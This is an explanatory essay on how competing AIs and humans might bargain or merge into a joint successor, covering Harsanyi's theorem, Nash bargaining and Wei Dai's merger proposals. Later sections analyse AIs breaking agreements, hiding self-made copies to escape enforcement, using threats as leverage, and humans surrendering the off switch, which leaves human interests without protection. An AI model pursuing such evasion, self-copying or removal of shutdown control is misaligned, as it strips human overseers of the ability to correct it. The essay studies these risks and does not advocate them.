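# Merged Utility Functions: Which Values Would Survive a Bargain Between Competing AIs and Humans

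## Multipolar transitions, utility functions and weighted sums

A multipolar transition is a shift to advanced AI that leaves several parties with different goals, AI or human, holding real power. The opposite case is a singleton, a single agent that no rival can challenge. Under a singleton, the future depends almost entirely on what that agent values. After a multipolar transition, which values survive, including human ones, also depends on whether the parties trade, fight, sign treaties or merge.

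The usual starting point is chapter 11, *Multipolar scenarios*, of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought a world with many powers might not stay that way. One could pull ahead in a further round of technological progress, or they could unify by treaty. A treaty would let them avoid wars and arms races, settle space at a sensible pace, and take time to vet new AI designs. An agent that needs only a modest share of the universe to get nearly everything it wants has a further reason to sign, since a winner-takes-all fight might leave it with nothing.

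Cheating on a treaty would be hard to detect, because digital minds can design a weapon and leave hardly any physical trace. Lie detectors would help, but Bostrom pointed out that an official could order the cheating, order her subordinates to hide it from her, and then erase her own memory of the orders. His remedy is an enforcement agency strong enough to overrule any signatory, with all the parties jointly overseeing its design. Such an agency would in effect be a singleton, so a multipolar world could end, by agreement, with one agent in charge. The outcome would then depend heavily on the goals the parties give that agent. Bostrom wrote only that it would serve the interests of everyone with a say in its construction.

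Writers disagree about whether humans should hope for a multipolar outcome. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, suggests that it is likely to be safer, because humans are less likely to lose all their power when no single AI has it all. Bostrom was less optimistic, concluding that even a stable multipolar world would not guarantee an attractive result. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) opens a series on how far human values could survive among many AIs, depending on how well alignment succeeds, and rightly describes the exercise as highly speculative. But one part of the question, what it could mean for a single agent to act on behalf of several parties, has a fairly exact answer.

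### Utility functions and their units

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent maximizes the expected value of that number. The numbers come from choices between gambles, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) illustrate with fruit in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries somewhere in between. Bananas get a utility of 1 and coconuts 0. Ann can have either a strawberry for certain or a lottery that gives her a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. Her utility for a strawberry is the value of s at which she is indifferent between the two. Suppose that value is 0.6, and that the same procedure gives apples a utility of 0.2.

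Suppose she is offered an even chance of a strawberry or an apple. She likes the strawberry as much as a 60 percent chance of a banana, and the apple as much as a 20 percent chance of a banana, so we can replace each fruit with its equivalent lottery. She now gets a banana with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and a coconut otherwise. The gamble therefore has a utility of 0.4, which is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This average is called the expected utility.

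The procedure works for any agent whose preferences meet four conditions, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The agent can rank any two prospects (completeness). If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not reverse the agent's ranking of them (independence). A small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed (continuity).

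The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. If bananas scored 50 and coconuts 10, instead of 1 and 0, strawberries would score 40 × 0.6 + 10 = 34. That is still 60 percent of the way from coconuts to bananas, so the new scale describes exactly the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

For one agent this is harmless, but with two it matters a lot, because someone may want to add their utilities together. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) explained that the zeros do not matter to a sum, but nobody can add different people's utilities unless all of them are in the same units. He thought that people could compare their units, imperfectly, because the same psychological laws lie behind everyone's differing tastes. It is hard to see what would allow such a comparison between a person and an AI with a very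 different kind of mind. Another approach is to rescale every party's utilities so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. This convention is slightly odd, though, since discovering a new and worse catastrophe would change everyone's units.

### What two parties could agree on

In a simple example, two parties, A and B, divide some resources, and a graph shows A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. If A takes all the resources, the outcome is (10, 0), and if B takes them all, it is (0, 10). A careful division reaches (7, 7), because each party has better uses for some of the resources than the other does. A clumsy division reaches only (4, 5). The parties can also agree to let chance decide. A coin flip between "A takes all" and the careful division has expected utilities of (8.5, 3.5), the midpoint of the line between those two outcomes.

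The feasible set contains every outcome the two parties could bring about, including lotteries. Its Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. Here the frontier is a bent line from (10, 0) through (7, 7) to (0, 10). The clumsy division lies inside the frontier, so both parties could gain by moving outward.

The disagreement point is what each party expects if they make no deal. In Bostrom's chapter, the likely alternative to a deal is some form of fighting, which one side might win or which might never end. Suppose that, after allowing for the damage and the odds, A expects 3 from fighting and B expects 2, which puts the disagreement point at (3, 2). Then A will refuse any deal that gives it less than 3, and B any deal that gives it less than 2. This rules out both ends of the frontier, including "A takes all", even though that outcome is Pareto-optimal.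 The part of the frontier between roughly (9.1, 2) and (3, 8.7) remains.

Because this range is wide, the parties may disagree about which point to choose. Bostrom gave the example of two people who could make a dollar together but who each feel entitled to sixty cents, so the deal falls through and neither gets anything. Economists have proposed several rules for picking one point from the range. The best known is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

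The parties could also choose by weighted sum, multiplying each party's utility by a weight and picking the outcome with the highest total. With equal weights of 1, "A takes all" scores 10, the careful division scores 14 and "B takes all" scores 10, so the careful division wins. If B instead reports its utilities in units a tenth the size, its 7 becomes 70 and its 10 becomes 100. Nobody's preferences have changed, but with the same equal weights the totals are now 10, 77 and 100, and B gets everything. Cutting B's weight to a tenth would restore the original totals. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the units are fixed. Adding 50 to all of B's utilities, by contrast, raises every total by the same amount and doesn't change which outcome wins.

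### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) gives the classic argument for why a group should use a weighted sum of utilities, rather than a product or the utility of whoever is worst off. Harsanyi's "group" was society as a moral observer would judge it, but the mathematics applies to any collection of agents.

The premises are these. Every member ranks lotteries by expected utility. The group as a whole does so too. All of them attach the same probabilities to events. And whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent as well. From this it follows that the group's utility function must have the form

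W = w1·U1 + w2·U2 + ... + wn·Un,

plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's sketch of the reason needs only Ann, a second person called Bob, and some more fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least. On the group's scale, let "both get bananas" score 1 and "both get coconuts" score 0. How does the group value the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry? Call the unknown number x, and compare two coin flips:

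- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry; tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut; tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In both flips, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is therefore indifferent between the flips, so by the last premise the group must be too. The expected utility of the top flip is half of x. So x, the group's value for the joint outcome, is the sum of a term for Ann (its value for "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob") and a term for Bob (its value for "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob").

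We can then work out each piece. If Ann's utility for an apple is a, she is indifferent between the apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a. Bob gets a coconut either way, so he is indifferent too. The group therefore values "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" at a times w, where w is its value for "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob". Likewise, if Bob's utility for a strawberry is s, the group values "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" at s times v, where v is its value for "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob". Hence x = w·a + v·s, a weighted sum. The additive form comes from the way probabilities multiply and add, and the indifference premise lets us apply it to the group's gambles as well as each person's.

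The derivation also shows that Ann's weight is the value the group puts on giving Ann her best outcome while Bob has his worst, but the premises don't determine what that value should be.

The premises do not even guarantee that each party's weight is positive. A group that ranked outcomes by U1 − U2 would count the second party's gains as losses, but it would still be indifferent whenever both members were. Ruling this out requires a stronger premise, known as Strong Pareto, under which the group prefers any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) explain that this condition makes all the weights positive. They add that without a further condition, more than one set of weights may represent the same group preferences.

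The standard objection to the theorem, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk link to the economist Amartya Sen, accepts the premises but disputes what the conclusion means. The utility numbers come from rankings of gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is, so their sum need not be a sum of well-being. This matters a great deal to a utilitarian but much less to bargainers, who each want their own utility function maximized whatever it measures.

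Other critics reject the premise that the group maximizes expected utility. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave the example of a good that only one of two people can have. If it is equally good for either to have it, a weighted sum rates a coin flip as highly as giving the good to one of them. Many people feel that the flip is better because it gives both a fair chance, and a group that agrees with them violates independence. This objection carries weight in ethics but less in a bargain, where a party will give something up for a fair chance only if its own utility function rewards fairness. Another doubt is that some agents cannot rank every pair of options. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the result to such agents, but it replaces each utility function with a set of functions and the single weighted sum with a set of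 rules.

### The geometric version

The fruit argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob, so both can have bananas at once. This assumption fails for rivals who want the same resources. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's original theorem holds without it, though the proof then uses linear algebra and is less intuitive. A shorter argument works for bargainers and doesn't assume that the group has preferences of its own. It requires only that the parties take every available mutual gain and can use lotteries.

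Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider two principals choosing a policy for a machine that will act for both. The machine can pick between policies at random at the start and then stick with its pick. If it follows one policy with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7, each principal's expected utility is the average of what the two policies offer, weighted by those probabilities. So if two pairs of expected utilities are feasible, every point on the straight line between them is too, which makes the feasible set convex.

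If a ruler is laid across the graph paper, all the points along its edge have the same weighted sum, and the weights determine its tilt. As the ruler slides outward from the origin, the last feasible point it touches has the highest weighted sum available. Because the boundary of the feasible set has no dents, the ruler can be tilted to touch any given point on the Pareto frontier last. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes a weighted sum for some choice of nonnegative weights. Conversely, any policy that maximizes a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive.

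Lotteries are essential here. Suppose that the best division A and B could manage were (4, 4) instead of (7, 7), and that they could not randomize. No other option would be better for both, so (4, 4) would be Pareto-optimal. But if the two weights add up to 1, one of them is at least a half, and giving everything to the party with that weight yields a weighted sum of at least 5, compared with 4 for the division, so no weights would select (4, 4). If the parties can flip a coin over who takes everything, their expected utilities are (5, 5), and (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

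If the parties also share their beliefs, the machine can compute both expected utilities from the same probabilities, and its goal reduces to one fixed utility function, w1·U1 + w2·U2. Any Pareto-optimal agent that A and B build will then act as though it were maximizing some such sum, even if nobody programmed it to. Parties who disagree about the facts need a more complicated goal.

The theorem barely constrains who gets what. In the drawing with the careful division, let A's weight be w and B's be 1 − w. The careful division has the highest weighted sum for every w between 0.3 and 0.7, so the parties could haggle over weights within that range without changing the outcome. At exactly 0.7, the division and "A takes all" tie, as does every lottery between them. Above 0.7, A gets everything, which is worse for B than fighting. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it doesn't take the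 disagreement point into account.

The post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The post argues that such an AI's utility function should contain no separate term for equality, and it leaves the weights unspecified. In moral philosophy, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, on which it makes no difference who enjoys which level of well-being. A party to a bargain has no reason to accept that principle unless it already values impartiality. An AI that controls most of the world's factories will want a larger weight than one that controls a few, and it can refuse to agree until it gets one.

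## Wei Dai's proposal that AIs build a joint successor

The idea that AIs with different goals would build one agent to act for all of them goes back at least to Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, began by considering companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge, and both options have ongoing costs.

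Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce their contracts. They also miss some worthwhile deals because each side has private information that it won't honestly share. Dai later illustrated this with a monopolist, in the discussion under his post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can.) In a made-up example, a machine part costs $2 to make, and one customer would pay up to $10 for it and another up to $4. A seller who knew this could charge each of them a penny less than their limit, and everyone would gain. But customers who expect that will understate their limits, so the seller has to pick one price for both. It makes $8 by selling one part at $10 and only $4 by selling two at $4, so it charges $10, and the other customer goes without a part that is worth twice what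 it costs to make.

A merger removes this problem, since one division of a company can pass parts to another at cost. But it brings agency costs, the losses that arise when the people doing the work have somewhat different goals from the owners. Managers expand their departments to gain power, workers slack off, and the owners have to keep paying for supervision.

Dai suggested that AIs could merge without those costs. Two AIs would agree on weights and build a new AI that maximizes the weighted average of their utility functions. (This is the same goal as maximizing the weighted sum, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which outcome scores highest.) During construction, each of the original AIs would check that the new one would pursue the agreed goal. Then they would transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Nobody would have to supervise the new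 AI afterwards, because its own goal would be the agreed compromise.

Dai thought the check would be much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running. This is presumably because an existing AI could show its partner one program and secretly run another, whereas both parties can watch a new machine from the beginning.

If AIs can merge that easily, there is no obvious reason only two would. Dai predicted that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton to get the most out of cooperation. Bostrom's treaty, enforced by a powerful agency, would have a similar result, but its signatories would continue to exist under an agency that could overrule them, rather than being replaced by a joint successor.

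Some minds may be unable to merge but able to rewrite their own goals. Dai thought a group of them could all adopt one combined utility function if they could enforce and verify the change, for example with the help of a trusted third party. He suspected that this process might stop just short of a single agent, because once only two blocs remain, there is no third party to help them. Building a successor solves part of this problem, since two blocs can inspect a new machine without a third party. But they still have to hand over their factories and weapons, and either could hold some back. Perhaps they could take turns making small transfers, so that neither ever gains much by stopping, but Dai leaves this open in his message.

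Dai also expressed a reservation about the whole picture, having argued before that intelligence is more than maximizing something. A mind may, for instance, want answers to philosophical questions. He guessed that an AI could deal with such goals first and treat the rest as maximization. Within two months he had found counterexamples to the weighted sum as well.

### Whether law would protect humans

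Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Dai thinks AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than humans can, with merging as one way to do it, and considers the consequences. One consequence concerns the economist Robin Hanson's argument in *Prefer Law to Values*.

Hanson had been to a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought trade and law mattered more. People who had to leave their country would look for a new one where their skills were in demand, nice things were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check, rather than choose by a survey of values. He thought the same goes for robots, as long as they are not vastly more capable than humans. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, and settle disputes with humans under a law that both sides accept,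 their values don't matter much.

Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to offer. Hanson compared them to retirees choosing a country to live in, who mostly need the locals to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves, even a small share of such a rich economy should buy humans a comfortable life.

The argument depends on robots and humans sharing the same law. Robots that rely on property rights to avoid fighting each other have a reason not to undermine those rights by robbing humans. Dai pointed out that merged AIs have no use for law among themselves, so this reason disappears. He concluded that, to the extent that AIs can merge, working to preserve today's legal institutions would probably be futile. He added that even if many humans survived in retirement, most of what the universe's resources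 could have achieved would probably go to waste.

This seems right for humans outside the merger. Humans powerful enough to join it would have a weight in the successor's goal, which is better than property rights. Those without such power would depend on the goodwill of an agent that nobody can take to court. It is hard to imagine power more centralized than that agent's, and a reader with a similar worry replied to Hanson's essay that any such law must include effective ways to prevent centralized power.

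*Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers some support for Hanson. It argues that agents with less empathy than humans would find it a bit easier to organize a majority to deny some minority the law's protection, because moral repulsion puts some people off joining such campaigns, but that empathy probably doesn't account for much of what holds law together. It acknowledges that criminals, some foreigners and hated minorities have sometimes fared terribly. Its reassurance applies best to a world of many separate agents, where organizing against a minority is difficult, and AIs that could merge would not have that difficulty.

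The strong can also sometimes defeat the weak without coordinating well. Spanish conquistadors fought one another during the conquests of both Mexico and Peru. So Hanson's plan could fail even if the AIs never merge, and Dai's argument adds another way it could fail.

### AIs that cannot merge

Dai also argued in his 2019 post that if AIs that coordinate well outcompete those that don't, a safe design has to keep the ability to coordinate, or it will lose to unsafe ones. His example was corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets humans shut down or change both itself and any successors it builds. Suppose such an AI wants to merge with one that no human controls. The second AI would have to give all its assets to a successor that the first AI's humans can switch off, which it has no reason to accept. Two AIs that are corrigible to different people have much the same problem.

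The humans could give up the off switch in order to join. They would then have no way to correct a mistake, and would have to rely entirely on the weight they had negotiated for their values and on how accurately their utility function described those values. This is awkward, because the AIs that humans can still correct are presumably among the most likely to bring human values into a bargain at all.

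AIs could also reduce coordination costs without merging. Companies today stop growing at some point because these costs rise faster than the number of people. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that most of these costs would vanish in a company whose workers are all AIs that want what the chief executive wants. Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy, if output were all that mattered. Some countries might realize this too, nationalize everything, and put it under an AGI loyal to a leader or a small group. The values of a few people would then prevail without any bargain between AIs.

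Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found much of this compelling but raised political objections. In the discussion under Dai's post, he wrote that laws already stop companies from gaining too much power, and that less efficient countries don't simply vanish. Dai agreed that they would not vanish, but expected them to fall further and further behind in resources and bargaining power, until their opinions hardly affected how the universe turned out. He also recalled, however, that many Western intellectuals had once believed on theoretical grounds that central planning would outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale for his own use of theory.

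### Whether AIs have utility functions to merge

The most common objection to Dai's 2019 post, which he said he had expected, is that AIs may not have explicit utility functions. Today's leading models are neural networks, whose behavior comes from billions of numbers set by training, and no group of those numbers is labeled "utility". Researchers can measure a model's preferences from its choices, but that is different from finding a function inside the model that they could copy into another machine. If AIs have no such function, saying that they could merge their utility functions may be no more helpful than saying that humans could merge theirs.

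Dai replied that nobody would need to write the function down. The AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, and the successor could optimize a weighted average of those parts' outputs. The outputs would have no common unit, though, and Dai accepted that the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks to settle the weights.

The values might also be too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate. In that case, Dai argued, AIs with separable values that were nearly as intelligent would outcompete the entangled ones, because they could merge and coordinate better. The strength of this argument depends on how much ability an AI loses by having separable values. The gains from merging might make up for a loss of a tenth but perhaps not a loss of half, and it is difficult to say in advance which is closer to the truth.

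In a 2023 discussion of whether AIs would coordinate well, Dai also said that an AI that improves itself will probably end up with a stable, explicit representation of its values, because that protects it from manipulation and gradual drift. Dai added that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise. The closest human equivalent is perhaps a couple raising children together, but Dai expected the AI version to take far fewer resources and be much more reliable.

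Dai also noticed that AIs with simple values, such as one that only wants paperclips, would have an advantage, since simple values are easier to make explicit and easier to negotiate over. Human values are neither simple nor explicit. So if the ability to merge decides who prospers, there may be a bias against values like ours even before the parties negotiate weights.

A harder problem in Dai's scheme is that each party must verify that the successor will pursue the agreed goal. If the successor is a trained neural network, nobody can simply read its goal from the code, and one skeptic in the 2023 discussion compared the idea to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. The parties would face the same alignment problem that human developers face now. Vastly superhuman AIs may have solved it, but AIs near the human level may not have. A weaker party would also have to check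 work that a stronger partner understands better.

Present systems offer only indirect evidence. In an exchange under *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, one commenter wrote that copies of Anthropic's model Claude can merge and share what they know far more easily than humans can. Another doubted it, because although a user can paste one copy's text into another, each copy can hold only so much text at once. Updating the network itself might get around that limit, but networks tend to forget old material as they learn new things. The exchange is also about pooling knowledge rather than goals. Copies of one model start out with much the same goals, so they provide little evidence about whether rivals could combine theirs.

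### Broken promises and hidden copies

AIs might even be worse than humans at keeping agreements. A government can usually find and punish a person who breaks a deal, because she has a body, but a program could copy itself to computers all over the world and hide. AIs could also differ from one another more than humans do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

Dai thought that enforcement was usually a bigger obstacle to cooperation than haggling. In his example, two countries know that if they fight, A will conquer B with probability 0.9, and the war will cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, let A take over on nine of the ten numbers, and save the money. But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway. B's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B is worse off for having agreed. B might instead surrender in return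 for compensation, but A could take it back afterwards.

An AI in A's position might have even fewer scruples. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI can get the practical benefits of honor without having a human sense of it. Humans sometimes keep their word to a partner who can no longer do anything for them, but there is little reason to expect this of a very different mind. A merger is attractive partly because it requires so little honor. Once A and B have handed everything over, neither has an army to break the deal with, and the successor does not want to break it. A hidden copy of A would still be a nuisance, but it would start with almost nothing against an agent that holds both sides' resources.

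Copies may also be fairly reliable partners for each other. In a comment on Neyer's *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that he might not fully trust copies of himself, but would trust them far more than the rest of the world. Such trust would help one AI run a large organization, but it wouldn't help two AIs with different goals.

Dai's more general reply to doubts about coordination was that AI designers can explore a much larger range of minds than biological evolution has, that some of those minds will coordinate much better than humans, and that competition will favor them. One critic answered that evolution often rewards organisms that benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai responded that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. That is a reasonable reply, but the mechanism still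 has to be found.

Hanson was not persuaded either. He held that many factors besides values affect coordination, and that even agents with identical values can coordinate poorly. Dai wrote that he could not find where Hanson had listed these factors, and that Hanson had not answered when asked. Shah suggested one from his own experience of large companies. He had trouble there because the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand, not because he wanted something different from the company. Dai thought that a company of fully aligned workers could avoid most of this problem by splitting into nearly independent divisions. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger cost, while Dai remained somewhat unsure. The relative size of these costs matters a great deal because merging removes only those that come from conflicting aims.

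### Merging and efficient trade

Dai once described building a joint successor as something humans cannot do. A commenter objected that economists already have a name for the result. According to an idea associated with Ronald Coase, parties who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcome, and so one that maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. As a group, they would therefore act much like a merged successor. Humans fall short of this because of transaction costs, which AIs would have too.

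Another commenter pointed out that noble families used to arrange marriages for a similar reason, to avoid damaging conflicts by producing joint heirs. Dai replied to the comparison with children that humans usually hand over their resources as late as possible, whereas the AIs in his proposal would do so as soon as possible. This suggests that coordination is not the main reason people have children, though some dynasties may have had it in mind.

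The Coase objection seems correct about where merging leads, and Dai's 2008 message is compatible with it, since he recommended merging as the more efficient way to get there. But outsiders could fare very differently depending on whether AIs trade or merge. As Hanson hoped, the property and contract rules that AIs need for trade might also protect humans, but AIs that merge don't need those rules.

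Neither route settles how much each party gets, and Dai still counts part of that question as open. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), his list of AI risk problems he has tried to make clearer to others, includes the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something one could in principle work out, such as a distant digit of pi. Two AIs might both have all the data needed to predict which of them would win a war, but not have done the calculation. They may both prefer to fix the weights before they know the answer, as people buy insurance before a fire. But each then has a reason to do the calculation secretly first and sign only if it expects to lose.

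## Paperclips and thumbtacks at 60 to 40: how power sets the weights

Dai's 2008 message left the AIs to agree on their own weights. In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a speculative essay about superintelligences in many universes, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that each AI's weight should match its chance of winning a war against the other. He posted the essay on April Fools' Day, which gave him some deniability, as Issawiki's notes on the essay point out. People still took the idea seriously, and LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, has an entry on it called "values handshakes" that quotes the main passage.

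In Alexander's story, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet, either could lose everything by fighting. Both would use matter for weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might then be too weak to hold off a third party, and the loser might try to destroy the universe to thwart its conqueror.

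So the AIs build a successor instead, which shares their values "in proportion to their strength (or chance of military victory, or whatever)". If both know that the paperclip AI would win with probability 0.6, the successor makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander thought this was better than a treaty that gives each AI half the universe. Some matter may suit paperclips and some thumbtacks, and the successor can put each kind to its best use without any trading. The successor would also face outside threats as a single agent.

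Alexander also supposed that the AIs might both know in advance who would win, which would make the fighting redundant. This doesn't fit well with the rest, because if both know that the paperclip AI would win, the odds are 100 to 0 and his rule gives the thumbtack AI nothing.

### A mix and a weighting

Alexander's mix differs from weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in a weighted sum. Suppose the universe holds 100 units of matter, and each unit can become one paperclip or one thumbtack. Suppose also that both AIs have linear values, so doubling the number of paperclips always doubles their value to the paperclip AI, and the same is true of thumbtacks for the thumbtack AI.

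A successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.6 from each unit it turns into a paperclip and 0.4 from each unit it turns into a thumbtack. With 100 units, it makes 100 paperclips and scores 60. A mix of 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks would score only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. The thumbtack AI won't agree to this merger because it would get no thumbtacks, whereas a war would give it a 40 percent chance of winning whatever was left.

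Moving the weights closer together doesn't help. With weights of 0.51 for paperclips and 0.49 for thumbtacks, the successor still makes only paperclips, and reversing the weights leads it to make only thumbtacks. At exactly equal weights, every mix scores 50, so the successor has no reason to prefer 60–40 to any other. Without a lottery between the two goals, no choice of weights will reliably produce the mix Alexander had in mind.

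The same difficulty can arise inside one mind. *Respecting your local preferences* describes a hypothetical person who is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third devoted to video games. The larger part first proposes spending all the time on saving the world, since 2/3 is bigger than 1/3. The smaller part rejects this, and the two bargain.

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a 60–40 mix if the AIs' values have the right kind of diminishing returns. Suppose each AI's utility is the logarithm of its output, so that going from 10 paperclips to 20 is worth as much as going from 20 to 40. An extra paperclip is then worth about 1 divided by the number that already exist. At 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, one more paperclip adds about 0.6/60 to the weighted sum, and one more thumbtack adds about 0.4/40. Both are 0.01, so the successor stops there. Alexander's proposal works for AIs like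 that, but his paperclip AI seems to want the whole universe, which sounds more like linear values.

### Nash's bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash gave a more careful account of where two bargainers would end up. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that both are highly rational, that each fully knows the other's preferences, and that they are equally skilled at bargaining. He set each party's utility at the disagreement point to zero, so that the numbers measure gains from the deal, and left the units free. He then imposed three conditions on the outcome:

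- The parties never settle on an outcome if another would be better for both.
- If they would choose some outcome from a large set of options, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- If the set of options looks the same when the parties swap places, they gain equally.

Only one rule satisfies all three, whatever units the parties use. It selects the outcome with the largest product of gains.

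Nash's proof starts from the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains, measured in units that make each party's gain there exactly 1. No feasible outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If (3, 0) were feasible, for example, a lottery with a 10 percent chance of (3, 0) and a 90 percent chance of (1, 1) would also be feasible. Its expected gains would be (1.2, 0.9), whose product is 1.08, but the largest feasible product is 1. The same argument rules out any outcome above the line where gains add up to 2.

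So every feasible outcome lies on or below that line. We can enlarge the set of options to a big square that has one side on the line and looks the same when the parties swap places. In the square, the parties must gain equally and waste nothing, so they choose (1, 1). Because (1, 1) was also in the original set, the second condition makes it the answer for that set too.

The proof also gives the weights. In the rescaled units, the solution has the highest plain sum. Rescaling divided each party's utility by its gain, so in the original units the solution maximizes a weighted sum in which each weight is

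w = 1/(u − d),

where u is what the party gets from the deal and d is what it expects without one. Only the ratio between the weights matters.

In Nash's own example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each has his own utility for every item, and they have no money. At the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and gets the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so their weights are 1/12 and 1/5, a ratio of 5 to 12.

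Suppose they had instead handed all nine items to a successor with those weights. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so it counts for 50 if Bill gets it and 12 if Jack does. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so it counts for 10 with Bill and 12 with Jack. The successor would therefore give the pen to Bill and the ball to Jack. The other seven items would also go where Nash's solution puts them.

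Jack's larger weight doesn't mean he is more powerful, since weights also depend on the units. With the units fixed, though, power can affect the weights through d. If a party's alternative to the deal improves and the outcome stays the same, the party gains less from the deal and its weight rises.

The advantage of multiplying utilities is that doubling one party's utilities doubles every product, so the same outcome still wins. The post *Gains from trade* objects that the multiplication "makes no intrinsic sense at all", which may be true, but the product isn't meant to measure anything.

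Models of haggling also support Nash's solution. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a report on how distant agents could cooperate, reviews one by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two parties take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is some chance that the talks collapse. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the agreement approaches Nash's solution. This makes the solution a plausible prediction of what two parties would agree to, at least if they know each other as well as the model assumes.

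### When all matter is alike

To apply Nash's solution to the 100 units of matter, suppose the whole universe is worth 1 to each AI and a war would destroy 20 percent of it. The paperclip AI expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, and the thumbtack AI expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A deal saves the 0.2 that war would destroy. Because each unit of matter is worth the same to both AIs, the product of their gains is largest when they split this saving equally, which gives the paperclip AI 0.58 and the thumbtack AI 0.42.

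Each AI's implied weight is 1/0.1, so the weights are equal. In this world, power determines the division but doesn't affect the weights. If the paperclip AI had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would expect 0.72 from war and its rival would expect 0.08. The solution would then be (0.82, 0.18), so each AI would still gain 0.1 and the weights would still be equal.

The Pareto frontier is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so equal weights make every outcome on it equally good. The AIs therefore can't rely on a successor with equal weights to produce a 58–42 split, because it would rate 100–0 just as highly. They have to write the split into the deal separately.

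The solution is also slightly more equal than Alexander's 60–40, and it becomes more equal the more war would destroy. If war destroyed nothing, Nash's solution would be 60–40. If it destroyed 80 percent of the universe, the solution would be 52–48, and if it destroyed everything, 50–50. So the dangers Alexander listed as reasons to merge are also reasons for the weaker AI to hold out for more than 40 percent.

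Even an AI that is certain to lose a war gets something from the bargain. If the paperclip AI would definitely win but the war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, the disagreement point is (0.8, 0) and the solution is (0.9, 0.1). The thumbtack AI gets its tenth only because fighting it would destroy resources, which is also why an AI can gain by making threats.

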